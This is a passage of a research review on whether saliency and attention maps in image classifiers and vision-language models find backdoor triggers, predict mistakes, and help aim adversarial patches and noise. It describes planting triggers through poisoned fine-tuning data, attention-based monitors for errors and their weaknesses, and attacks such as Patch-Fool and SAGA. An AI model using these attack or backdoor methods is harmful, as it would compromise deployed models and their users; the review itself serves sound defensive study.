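A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants through the training data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square, to some training images and gives them all the same target answer. The trained model behaves normally on images without the trigger and gives the target answer on images with it. A faithful map of a triggered image should mark the trigger.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 image classifiers and tested seven saliency methods. They drew a box around the brightest part of each map and divided the area it shared with the trigger by the total area the two covered. They also replaced the pixels in the box with those from the original image and checked whether the classifier then gave the right answer.

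No method was best for every model. LIME restored the right answer most often, but its average overlap with the trigger ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. For one ResNet-50 with a 20×20-pixel trigger, Grad-CAM's boxes restored every answer because they covered the whole trigger, but they also covered so much else that the overlap was only 0.16. Such a map is good enough to remove a trigger but doesn't locate it precisely.

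In VLMs, researchers have looked mainly at attention. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on data in which 10 per cent of the images had a black square in the centre as a trigger. In a square photograph, the trigger overlaps only about four of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens. It worked on 97 per cent of the science questions whose images contained it. In example maps, attention gathered on the trigger only in some layers.

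To measure this, they calculated the entropy of the attention over visual tokens in each layer:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

The entropy is zero if all the attention is on one token and highest if it is spread evenly. The method used only the layers where the entropies of the training images formed two well-separated groups, and flagged the images with low average entropy. For LLaVA on the science questions, 98.8 per cent of the flagged images contained the trigger, and the method found 94.7 per cent of all triggered images. When it used every layer, only 48.1 per cent of the flagged images contained the trigger.

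These figures show that attention became concentrated, but not where, because a map with one attention sink would also have low entropy. Only the example maps show that attention concentrated on the trigger.

*Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) measures how much attention falls on the trigger in models that list the objects in an image and the relations between them. Over 1,000 images, the trigger's share of one model's last-layer attention rose from 0.17 per cent before the backdoor to 7.7 per cent after it, a 45-fold increase that still left over 90 per cent of the attention elsewhere. In another model, the share fell slightly in the last layer and rose only in the layer before it. Checking only that model's last layer would have missed a trigger that controlled the output.

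Attention can also reveal triggers in text. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) found that the text encoder's attention concentrated on the trigger words when they were present, and on the start-of-text marker when the text was ordinary.

### Needle in a Patched Haystack

Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, planted a target in the image instead of a flaw in the model. They were testing the maps of ColPali, a model that finds document pages matching a text query. ColPali represents the query as vectors $q_i$ and the page as vectors $d_j$, one per image patch, and scores the page by

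$$\sum_i \max_j\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

ColPali matches each query vector with the most similar patch vector. Its map shows how similar one query word is to every patch.

Zimmermann and Boussard matched the size of each test page to the model's patch grid, so that the target did not straddle cells by accident. They made four kinds of page:

- a black square on a white page
- a single word on a white page
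- a word surrounded by copies of a different word
- a word surrounded by meaningless filler text

They placed the target at every position in the grid and recorded whether the brightest cell was on the target, how far away that cell was, and what share of cells ranked above the target.

On the pages with a black square, ColPali's brightest cell was never the right one, although the square was often among the brightest. A ring of cells near the bottom left behaved abnormally, which the researchers traced to the model's vision encoder. ColQwen, a similar model, was also biased towards the bottom left. Both models did better the more the pages resembled real documents, and slightly worse when the surrounding word was related in meaning to the target.

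Such maps mislead partly because information mixes between image patches, so the brightest cell may hold content from elsewhere on the page. Zimmermann and Boussard also object that similarity has no direct link to the model's decision. This is only partly true of ColPali, because the highest similarity for each query word is added directly to the page's score. The other similarities don't count. If a word's two highest similarities are 0.50 and 0.49, their cells look almost the same on the map, but only the first affects the score.

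The researchers did not check that the page's score depended on the target, which weakens the test. ColPali was trained to match text with documents, so a black square may have had little effect on the score. If so, a map that missed the square could still be faithful. The failures on pages with a single word are stronger evidence that the maps are unfaithful, since nothing else on the page could match the query.

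### Compact cues and diffuse weaknesses

Most of these cues are small, have sharp edges and almost completely determine the answer. A map that misses one is unlikely to find a subtler weakness, but one that finds them may still miss weaknesses that are spread out or depend on several regions together.

Some experiments also tested triggers that were spread across the image. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compared a trigger pasted in one place with a faint pattern blended into the whole image. Attention was concentrated on the pasted trigger but spread out for the blended one. The spread-out attention may be faithful, since the pattern is everywhere, but it gives a defender no region to inspect. When Rong and colleagues scattered several triggers across each image, the share of flagged images that contained triggers fell from 98.8 to 78.8 per cent.

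A trigger's size can also affect how well a saliency map finds it, though larger triggers are not always harder to find. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the trigger from 20 to 60 pixels across in a VGG-16 with the trigger in the corner, the gradient map's overlap with the trigger fell from 0.54 to 0.27, because the map marked only the trigger's edges. In an AlexNet with randomly placed triggers, the overlap rose from 0.57 to 0.74.

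The successes also come from images that already contain the cue, so they are evidence about diagnosis. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoored VLM's attention on a clean image as falling on much the same regions as a normal model's, so the clean map gives no sign of the backdoor. If the trigger works at any position, the true vulnerability map $V$ is high in every region large enough to hold it, and a heatmap that singles out a few regions cannot represent that.

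## Does attention predict ordinary mistakes?

VLMs also make mistakes on images that nobody has tampered with. People often use the attention map to judge whether an answer, such as "red" for the bus photograph, is likely to be wrong. They trust the answer more when the map shows one tight bright spot on the bus than when it shows scattered spots. If that judgement were sound, a monitoring system could send answers with scattered attention to a person for checking.

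### Sharp and scattered attention

Mann and colleagues call this idea the Attention–Confidence Assumption, and they built the VLM Reliability Probe to test it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they average the attention over all heads and all tokens of the answer, then rescale the weights on the image patches so that they add up to 1. They describe the shape of the resulting map with two numbers:

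- Entropy, which rises as attention spreads out, up to about 6.4 for the 576 patches of a LLaVA image.
- The number of extra clusters. The researchers keep the brightest patches, using a cut-off of 30 per cent of the attention, count the groups of patches that touch along an edge, and subtract one. A map with a single bright spot therefore scores 0.

They tested whether these numbers correlated with correct answers on 3,090 questions, apparently 1,000 about whether an object is present, 2,000 about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended. The correlation was −0.012 for entropy (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for clusters (−0.034 to 0.036), so any linear relationship in the pooled data is too weak to be useful.

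A pooled correlation can be zero because opposite relationships cancel out, and Mann and colleagues give examples of both. In about 15 per cent of the failures they reviewed, attention was tightly focused on the right object, as when LLaVA attended only to a chair and denied that it was there. In about 22 per cent of correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" But cancellation between question types can't be the whole explanation, because the shape of attention barely separated right from wrong answers even on the object-presence questions alone. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.501 to 0.505 in the three models, where chance is 0.5.

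To check whether entropy and cluster counts are too crude, the researchers trained a neural network on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers (18,432 numbers per question), with each answer labeled correct or incorrect. It reached an AUROC of 0.725 on the object-presence questions. The maps therefore contain information about errors, but not in a form a person could see in a heatmap. More training data might have improved the result, since the network had so many inputs and the benchmark has only 1,000 questions.

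A similar classifier trained on LLaVA's hidden state at the best layer reached 0.956. The layer matters a great deal, since a linear classifier on the last layer scored only 0.620. For PaliGemma, even the best layer gave only 0.738. Asking the model ten times and measuring how often it gave its most common answer scored 0.78 to 0.81 across the three models, but used ten times the compute.

The model's confidence predicted errors only slightly better than the shape of attention did on these questions, scoring 0.53 to 0.55. On two other benchmarks, PaliGemma's confidence predicted errors better than its hidden states did, so no single signal was best on every benchmark.

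The companion paper *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations from the same experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

### Why a necessary region can be uninformative

Masking the 30 per cent of image patches that received the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues give no figure for Qwen2-VL.

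This is compatible with the near-zero correlations because masking compares the same questions with and without a region, whereas the correlation compares different questions. Suppose a model attends to the bus in each of 100 photographs and gets its colour right in 80. Covering the bus lowers this to 30, so the model needs that region. But the attention map looks the same for the 80 right answers and the 20 wrong ones, so it can't be used to predict which answers are wrong.

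The masking result is weaker than it looks, because neither paper reports the effect of masking 30 per cent of the patches at random. Their random controls concern neurons, not image patches. Hiding almost a third of an image would probably lower accuracy whichever patches were hidden. In the deletion test by Zhu and colleagues, random masking alone lowered the score by about 6 points, although the model and benchmark were different. The drops in accuracy show that the models use the image, but not how much better attention is than chance at finding the parts they use.

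In one of the failures, PaliGemma answered wrongly even though its attention was focused. Given a photograph of a dog in a red collar on a surfboard, and asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, it answered "No" with a probability of 55 per cent. Its attention formed a single spot on the dog, and the entropy was among the lowest 15 per cent in the dataset. The failure is less striking because the question was about the collar, and attention focused on the dog need not have been focused on the collar.

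The researchers then applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states and found that "Yes" gained probability over the first ten layers but lost it by layer 14. In this case, the model seems to have picked up some evidence for the right answer and then discarded it.

More generally, they measured the correct answer's lead in score over its strongest rival at each layer. At the layer where visual information had the most effect, between 48 and 82 per cent of the growth in this lead came from the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately after attention has moved information between tokens. An attention map does not show that processing. But attention can contribute to errors too. In layers 21 to 28 of LLaVA, it accounted for 72 per cent of a fall in the correct answer's lead.

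### Right place, wrong answer

Entropy and cluster counts measure how concentrated attention is, but not whether it is in the right place. If a question is about a bus, attention focused on a lamp post would score as well as attention focused equally tightly on the bus. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) measured where attention fell, using questions about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence.

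In the deeper layers of six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, tokens inside the boxes received more attention on average than other visual tokens, even when the answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result. These are averages, so they don't show how often the models attended to the right evidence when they answered wrongly.

If a model attends to the evidence but fails to use it, making the evidence more prominent might help. Liu and colleagues tested this in four steps:

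1. Use about 100 questions with marked evidence to find the 10 per cent of layers whose attention best picks out the boxes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19.
2. For a new question, average the attention over these layers and smooth out isolated bright cells.
3. Darken the image where attention is low, down to half its original brightness.
4. Ask the question again with the altered image.

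The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the four datasets. The alternatives are a prompt telling the model to focus on the relevant evidence and a method that masks regions using Grad-CAM.

| Model | Original | Prompt only | Grad-CAM masking | Attention highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 38.8 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
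| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 73.9 | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 56.0 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 82.9 |

Highlighting raised every model's score, by 5.67 points on average. The four models that used their own attention gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. The other four, the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, ran out of memory during attention extraction, so the researchers highlighted their images using the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of these, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, had the largest gain, 11.1 points. This shows that a weaker model benefits when evidence is highlighted using a stronger model's attention, but not that the weaker model had already located that evidence.

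Some of that gain may come from the prompt. With the highlighted images, Liu and colleagues also told the models to use only words from the picture, which could by itself raise the number of exact matches. The "prompt only" condition did not include this instruction, and they did not try highlighting random regions. However, in a separate comparison, skipping layer selection lowered the score from 73.4 to 71.0, which suggests that the location of the highlighting matters.

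*SPD-Faith Bench* looks for the same gap in a spot-the-difference task. It contains 3,000 pairs of images that differ by one to five edits, each of which recolours, removes or moves an object. In some failures, attention was on the edited region but the text misdescribed the change. In others, attention missed the region and the model apparently guessed. The paper gives examples of both failures but does not count them. If both are common, a monitor that checks whether attention is on the relevant region would catch only the second kind.

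GLM-4.5V noticed that two images differed in 92.5 per cent of the pairs, the best result of the twelve models tested, but its reasoning scored only 58.3 per cent for agreement with the visual evidence. Noticing a change is easier than describing it, so this gap isn't evidence about attention.

### Measures that carry some signal

Other ways of summarising attention do predict some errors. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* that ordinary entropy rises with an object's size as well as with uncertainty. When all the attention is spread evenly over a bus, the entropy is 4.6 if the bus is nearby and fills 100 patches, but 1.4 if it is distant and fills four.

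To avoid this, they use a separate model to divide the image into categories such as "bus", "road" and "sky", add up the attention within each category, and calculate the entropy over categories. With $E$ as this entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $M$ as the share of all attention that goes to the image, they score each object word in a caption by

$$R = M(1-E)$$

and average the result over the heads in the middle layers. A high score means that the model attended to the image a lot and mostly to one kind of thing.

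On captions for 1,000 photographs, this score separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 for the 13B version. An earlier method that also uses attention in the middle layers reached 0.749 and 0.747, so the new score improves on it only slightly. An AUROC of 0.766 means that an invented object scores higher than a real one in almost a quarter of pairs. The score is therefore useful for ranking objects by risk, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular one.

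The same researchers also strengthened the model's attention, during generation, to visual tokens that many heads responded to. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 47.9 to 24.2 per cent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78.1 to 68.2 per cent. At a stronger setting, invented objects almost disappeared because the model named hardly any objects. Attention can therefore influence this kind of error, but part of the improvement may come from shorter or more cautious captions.

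The amount of attention on the image can also matter in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tested three such models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. By the end of the answer, attention to the marked evidence had typically fallen to less than half its initial level.

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the image received less attention at the last token of wrong answers than at the last token of right ones, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Some of the difference may be due to length, since longer text leaves less attention for the image and a model may write more on harder questions.

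Earlier in the reasoning, the relationship between attention and mistakes varied by benchmark. On HallusionBench, which includes images edited to contradict what a model may have learned, wrong answers came with less attention to the image throughout. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, wrong answers began with more attention to the image and ended with less. A model can sometimes read the numbers off a diagram once and do the rest as algebra, so less attention to the image does not always mean a mistake.

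This makes it hard to build a general warning system. Raghu and Pandev started with a monitor that accepts the 90 per cent of answers with the lowest uncertainty in the model's word choices. They then rejected the 5 per cent of accepted answers with the least attention to the image during the reasoning, and relaxed the uncertainty threshold so that the monitor still accepted 90 per cent overall. In 18 tests on a different benchmark from the one used for training, this change helped in 6 and hurt in 12. With GLM-4.6V-Flash, the error rate among accepted answers fell by 1.9 percentage points on expert-level science questions and rose by the same amount on MathVista. A monitor that uses attention would need to take the type of question into account.

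### From ordinary mistakes to attacks

Most of this evidence is correlational and comes from open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Mann and colleagues note that attention may track correctness more closely in larger models. The errors also arose without an attacker. Liu and colleagues found that highlighting helped LLaVA-NeXT-7B even when they added heavy random noise to the images or masked 30 per cent of the patches at random. But random noise mostly cancels out, unlike an attacker's changes.

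Errors and attacks may still be indirectly linked. If the scores for "red" and "green" are close, the model is more likely to be wrong, and an attacker needs a smaller change to switch the answer. A good predictor of errors might therefore also identify the photographs that are easiest to attack. It would not show where in the photograph to attack, because it gives one number for the whole answer. A low risk of error would not make a photograph safe either, because a misleading sign may change an answer that the model otherwise always gets right.

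## Guided and random placement of attacks on image classifiers

The most direct way to test whether a map shows where to attack is to attack the places it marks, attack other places in the same way, and compare the results. Researchers ran this comparison on image classifiers before running it on VLMs, and the practice of using heatmaps to aim attacks comes from that earlier work.

### What a fair test needs

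Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, computed a Grad-CAM map of each clean image, which they called a "vulnerability map", and pasted an adversarial patch where the map was brightest. The patch covered less than 2 per cent of the image, and the attack fooled the classifier Inception v3 99.58 per cent of the time. But they did not run the same attack at random positions, so the result does not show whether the map helped.

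In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) chose where to place adversarial patches by dividing a Grad-CAM map by a map of how easily people would notice a change. The patches covered 14 per cent of the image and made a ResNet-50 classify 99.5 per cent of images as "toaster". Two older attacks without this guidance reached 99.1 and 100 per cent. The guidance may have made the patches harder to see, which was the main aim, but success rates this close to 100 per cent leave little room for a better position to raise them.

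A fair test therefore uses the same attack, the same perturbation budget and the same number of optimisation steps for guided placement and for a random-placement control. The attack must be weak enough to fail often at random positions. Ideally, researchers also find the best position in each image by trying them all. Without that, they can't distinguish a poor map from an image in which position hardly matters. If $A$ is the attack success rate (ASR) under each rule, the share of the possible gain that a map achieves is

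$$G = \frac{A_{\text{guided}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, if random placement succeeds on 40 per cent of images, guided placement on 50 per cent and the best position on 90 per cent, $G$ is 0.2.

### Choosing individual pixels

One of the first attacks to use saliency changed a few pixels in images of handwritten digits. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, defined an adversarial saliency map for a target class $t$. With $F_j$ the network's output for class $j$, pixel $i$ scores

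$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial X_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial X_i}\right|$$

if raising the pixel's value increases the output for $t$ without increasing the total for the other classes, and 0 otherwise. Unlike an ordinary saliency map, this one describes the attacker's objective instead of the current answer. The attacker raises the highest-scoring pixels until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time and changed 4.02 per cent of the input on average, which is about 32 of a digit image's 784 pixels.

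This shows that the map was good enough for the attack, but not how much worse random pixels would have been. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) tested random pixels, though with a different kind of change. They set one random pixel at a time to an extreme value in images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs. At the highest setting, almost 80 per cent of the pixels they tried could cause an error alone. These values were far outside the range of a real image, so the result overstates what an attacker could do with a photograph. Pixels that could cause an error alone were less common in handwritten digits, probably because most of a digit image is empty background. Saliency may therefore be more useful for attacks on digits than on photographs.

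The same researchers then searched for pixels they could attack successfully using valid values. Their search changed some pixels, kept those that most reduced the probability of the right class, and then tested their neighbours. On ImageNet photographs, it needed to change about 0.5 per cent of the pixels. The top tenth of the gradient saliency map contained 23 per cent of the pixels it chose, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

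The map was clearly related to where the search succeeded, but most of the chosen pixels were outside its top tenth. The search began from a random tenth of the image and could have missed better pixels, so the overlap might understate the map's value. Attacking the most salient pixels directly would have settled this, but Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did not do so.

### Attacks from the background

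Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tested whether an attacker has to alter the main object. They put a square of noise near the corner of a photograph, where it covered about 2 per cent of the image and none of the object. When the noise could take values outside the normal pixel range, Inception v3 classified the image as the attacker's target class in 91 per cent of cases. Moving the noise by a single pixel restored the original answer.

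To make noise that works anywhere, they optimised it over random images and positions, then slid it across 100 new images. On average, the target class got a probability of at least 0.9 at 83 per cent of positions, and the network's prediction changed at 97 per cent. They tested noise with valid pixel values only in the bottom right corner, where the target class came first in 74.1 per cent of cases.

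How well the noise worked depended heavily on the image and the target class. With valid pixel values, the noise for "baseball" gave that class an average probability of 0.98 on photographs of bananas, but only 0.18 on photographs of academic gowns. The noise for "volcano" reached only 0.06 on the bananas. A map that ranks positions within one image cannot show these differences between images and target classes.

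*LaVAN* shows that an attack can succeed without covering the object the classifier recognises. It does not prove that position is irrelevant, because its averages do not separate positions on the object from positions in the background. Karmon and colleagues also did not compute saliency maps of the clean images, so the corners may not all have had low saliency.

They did examine gradients after the attack, taking gradient steps from each attacked image back towards the original answer and finding the noise-sized square with the largest total change. That square overlapped the noise in 0.15 per cent of images when the noise had out-of-range values and in 5.4 per cent when it had valid ones. A randomly placed square would overlap a square in the corner about 2.7 per cent of the time. This kind of map was therefore of little use even for finding noise that had already been added.

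### Designing an adversarial patch for its position

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) directly compared saliency-guided and random placement in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, a study mainly about semi-transparent adversarial patches. They optimised patches for 100 target classes against a ResNet-50 and tested each on 512 images. During both optimisation and testing, they placed the patch at the most salient location, a random one or the least salient one. They computed the saliency map from the gradient of the image's own class.

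The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for two groups of 15 target classes. The number before the slash is for the classes with middling success, and the number after it is for those with the lowest.

| Placement during optimisation | Tested at highest saliency | Tested at random | Tested at lowest saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest saliency | 88.8 / 47.5 | 82.1 / 34.3 | 73.3 / 23.8 |
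| Random | 89.7 / 42.7 | 84.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 23.8 |
| Lowest saliency | 72.9 / 25.6 | 65.3 / 18.8 | 88.5 / 49.7 |

Patches that Fendley and colleagues optimised at random positions scored higher when tested at the most salient location than at a random one. The gain was 7.8 points for the least effective group of classes, 5.6 for the middle group, and about one for the 15 most effective classes, which had little room to improve. The researchers call the gain slight and not statistically significant, and recommend random placement because it is nearly as good and takes less work.

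They do not report the test behind that conclusion. The published means and standard deviations imply a gain of about 3.6 standard errors in the middle group and 1.4 in each of the other two, if the classes are independent. The effect is small, but probably real in at least one group.

The bottom row of the table matters more for vulnerability, because $V$ takes the worst permitted change in each region, so the patches compared should be designed for their positions. Patches optimised for and tested at the least salient location did about as well as patches optimised for and tested at the most salient one (88.5 against 88.8 per cent in the middle group, and 49.7 against 47.5 per cent in the lowest). Saliency therefore had almost no predictive value in this comparison. It helped only with placing a patch that the attacker had not designed for a low-saliency location.

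### Attacking one to four image patches

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared attention, saliency and random choice as ways to choose where to attack vision transformers, the architecture behind most VLM encoders. The attack can change the pixels in up to four of an image's 196 patches by any amount. The paper tested it on three sizes of the DeiT transformer and three ResNets, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

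Attention selection takes the image patches that receive the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all heads and tokens. Saliency selection takes those with the largest average absolute gradient. This comparison optimized the attack only to cause a wrong answer, without the extra term that the full method uses to draw attention to the attacked patch. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Each cell lists random, saliency and attention selection in that order. The ResNets have no attention, so their cells list only the first two.

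| Model | 1 image patch | 2 image patches | 3 image patches | 4 image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 / 6.49 / 4.01 | 0.16 / 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 / 11.70 / 6.25 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 / 24.67 / 22.12 | 2.22 / 1.56 / 1.32 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 / 12.66 | 2.84 / 2.60 | 0.64 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.12 |
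| ResNet-50 | 31.57 / 24.00 | 9.66 / 6.65 | 3.12 / 2.56 | 0.60 / 1.04 |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 / 22.64 | 10.42 / 7.41 | 2.64 / 2.64 | 1.00 / 1.28 |

On the transformers, random choice was never more than 2.64 points behind the best rule. With one image patch, saliency was less effective than random choice on the two smaller transformers, by 4.3 points on DeiT-S. On the ResNets, saliency with one image patch lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 9.5 points more than random choice did. Fu and colleagues conclude that the attack is ineffective on ResNets without this guidance. That conclusion is too strong, since random choice already left the ResNets with only 20 to 32 per cent accuracy. With four image patches, random choice was slightly better than saliency on all three ResNets.

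Placing the attack by saliency instead of at random lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on ResNet-18 but only 0.1 on DeiT-B, a transformer. Accuracy under random placement was similar for the two models, at 20.4 and 24.8 per cent, so better placement could have lowered it by a similar amount on both. Transformers therefore probably seem less sensitive to position partly because of their architecture, and not only because the attack nearly always succeeds on them.

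The softmax argument may explain this, because an image patch that is changed without limit may draw a large share of the attention even if it had little in the clean image. A ResNet has no attention weights to manipulate. It combines neighbouring regions through filters that stay fixed after training, so an attack may depend more on being close to the evidence.

The choice of attention layer mattered about as much as whether attention was used at all. On DeiT-B, accuracy after the attack ranged from 21.0 to 24.0 per cent across the first six layers, and the least effective layer was barely better than random choice. Later layers were generally poorer guides, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the mixing of information between image patches. With the fifth layer, accuracy was 22.1 per cent in the main comparison and 21.0 per cent in this one, so a one-point difference may mean little.

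These results fit the prediction that attention is a poor guide when the attacker can make large changes, but they do not test the related prediction that it is a better guide for faint noise. Fu and colleagues also tested changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, and DeiT-S still classified 66.8 per cent of images correctly after an attack on one image patch. This leaves plenty of room for placement rules to differ in effect, but they report only guided placement under this limit. They also did not try all 196 positions, so the effect of the best placement is unknown.

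### Adversarial patches that work anywhere

In *Patch-Fool*, the attacked squares line up exactly with the model's image patches. Shao (2023) notes in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* that earlier attacks on transformers depended on this alignment, and that shifting the adversarial patch by one pixel could make those attacks much less successful. A sticker in a real scene would rarely line up this exactly.

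To remove this limitation, Shao trained a small network to generate adversarial patches and pasted each one at a random position during training. The table shows how often the attacked model gave the attacker's target answer when the patch was placed randomly in a 224×224-pixel image.

| Size of adversarial patch | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | SWIN-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 pixels | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
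| 64×64 pixels | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80×80 pixels | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

On ViT-B/16, enlarging the attacked area from 4.6 to 12.8 per cent of the image raised the success rate by 90 points. No placement rule in the studies of classifiers produced nearly as large an increase. At the largest size, using a map to place the attack could add at most 3 points. At the smallest, it might add a great deal, but Shao did not compare random positions with guided ones.

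### Trying every position

Unlike the other experiments, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) estimates the best position for a patch. Its dataset, PatchMap, uses ready-made adversarial patches, each optimised for a different target class. Kimhi et al. pasted each patch, in three sizes, at every second pixel across and down an ImageNet photograph, and recorded a ResNet-50's answer and confidence at each position.

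They also tested a rule that places the patch where it covers as much of an object as possible, using a separate model, DeepLab-v3+, to mark which pixels probably belong to the object. The table compares this rule with random placement for two of the patches. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct answer to any wrong one, and the "best" column gives the share of images in which the attack succeeds from at least one position.

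| Adversarial patch | Random | Guided by segmentation | Best | Share of the gap closed ($G$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50 pixels | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 16% |
| "Guitar", 50 pixels | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 6% |
| "Plate", 25 pixels | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 3% |
| "Guitar", 25 pixels | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5% |

Position clearly matters for these patches. For the larger "Plate" patch, choosing the best position every time would more than double the attack success rate (ASR). But using the object's location to place the patch achieves only about 16 per cent of that gain, and less for the other patches. On the five classifiers tested with the "Plate" patch, guidance added 3 to 7 points to the ASR, which is less than the average of 8 that Kimhi and colleagues state in their text.

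The gain may be small because, in their example maps, most of the positions that did the most damage were on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. Placing the patch near the middle of the image did not help either. Choosing the best of four fixed positions around the centre reached only 0.32 with the larger "Plate" patch, below the 0.39 of random placement.

The values of $G$ are approximate because the best-position figures presumably come from a small part of the dataset, perhaps not the same images as the figures for random and guided placement. Running the full sweep on all 50,000 images would take about 15 billion runs of the classifier, and Kimhi and colleagues report between 100 and 150 million. The experiment also has no plain grey square as a control, so some of the advantage of guided placement may come from covering the object rather than from what the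 patch adds.

The patches were also fixed in advance, so the best position for one may not be the most vulnerable region in the sense of $V$. The results of Fendley and colleagues suggest that position would matter less if the attacker redesigned the patch for each place.

PatchMap does not show how well saliency predicts vulnerability, because the segmentation map marks where an object is regardless of what the classifier under attack uses. A saliency map might do better, since it could pick out the part of the object that matters to the classifier. It might also do worse, since it might mark only edges.

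Researchers could find out from the released data without running new attacks. They could compute Grad-CAM, gradient and occlusion maps of the clean images for the same ResNet-50, look up the attack result at the position each map ranks highest, and calculate $G$. An edge detector and the segmentation map would be useful baselines, because a saliency map that did no better than these would add no information specific to the model.

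## Guided and random placement of attacks on multimodal models

Attacks on VLMs often spread faint noise over an image instead of pasting in an adversarial patch. Attention is most likely to be useful for this kind of attack, because the first-order effect of changing a token grows with its attention weight. Patch-Fool and PatchMap tested large changes to images on classifiers and found that guided placement usually worked only slightly better than random placement. Four newer attacks use a map to choose where to alter the input of a VLM or a robot, but only two of them were compared with random placement.

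### The correlation behind SAGA

Kwak and colleagues built SAGA (Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack), which adds noise to a photograph to make a VLM describe it as something else, for example a street scene as zebras in a zoo. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 16/255. The attacker needs no access to the target model. They compute the noise on CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text, and take the attention map from a separate open VLM.

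The case for using attention starts with a correlation study. The researchers paired each of 10 photographs with each of 5 target texts and sampled 20 random crops for each of the 50 pairs. In each crop, they took one gradient step and recorded the change in the attack's objective and the crop's average attention. They did this for every layer of LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and most layers showed a positive correlation between the two. For the attack, they then chose the best layer of each model, which was layer 17 for LLaVA-7B, layer 6 for LLaVA-13B and layer 29 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

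At its best layer, LLaVA-7B had a correlation of about 0.3 between attention and sensitivity, and the other two models had higher ones. At 0.3, attention accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in sensitivity. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the correlation, but luck alone can't easily explain it, because with 1,000 independent samples and no real relationship, the best of 36 layers would reach only about 0.07.

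However, the samples are not independent, because they come from only ten photographs. Pooling them also mixes differences between photographs with differences within each photograph, and only differences within a photograph can help an attacker choose a region. The objective is a CLIP similarity score, so the study relates one model's attention to the sensitivity of other models, not to changes in a VLM's answer.

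The paper also reports a correlation of 0.409, which concerns something else. It relates a region's attention before an attack to the attention it gains when the researchers attack the brightest tenth of the image. The softmax makes such a correlation likely. Suppose the brightest region starts with a share $m$ of the attention and loses $\Delta$ of it, while the logits elsewhere stay the same. The softmax then multiplies the attention of every other token by

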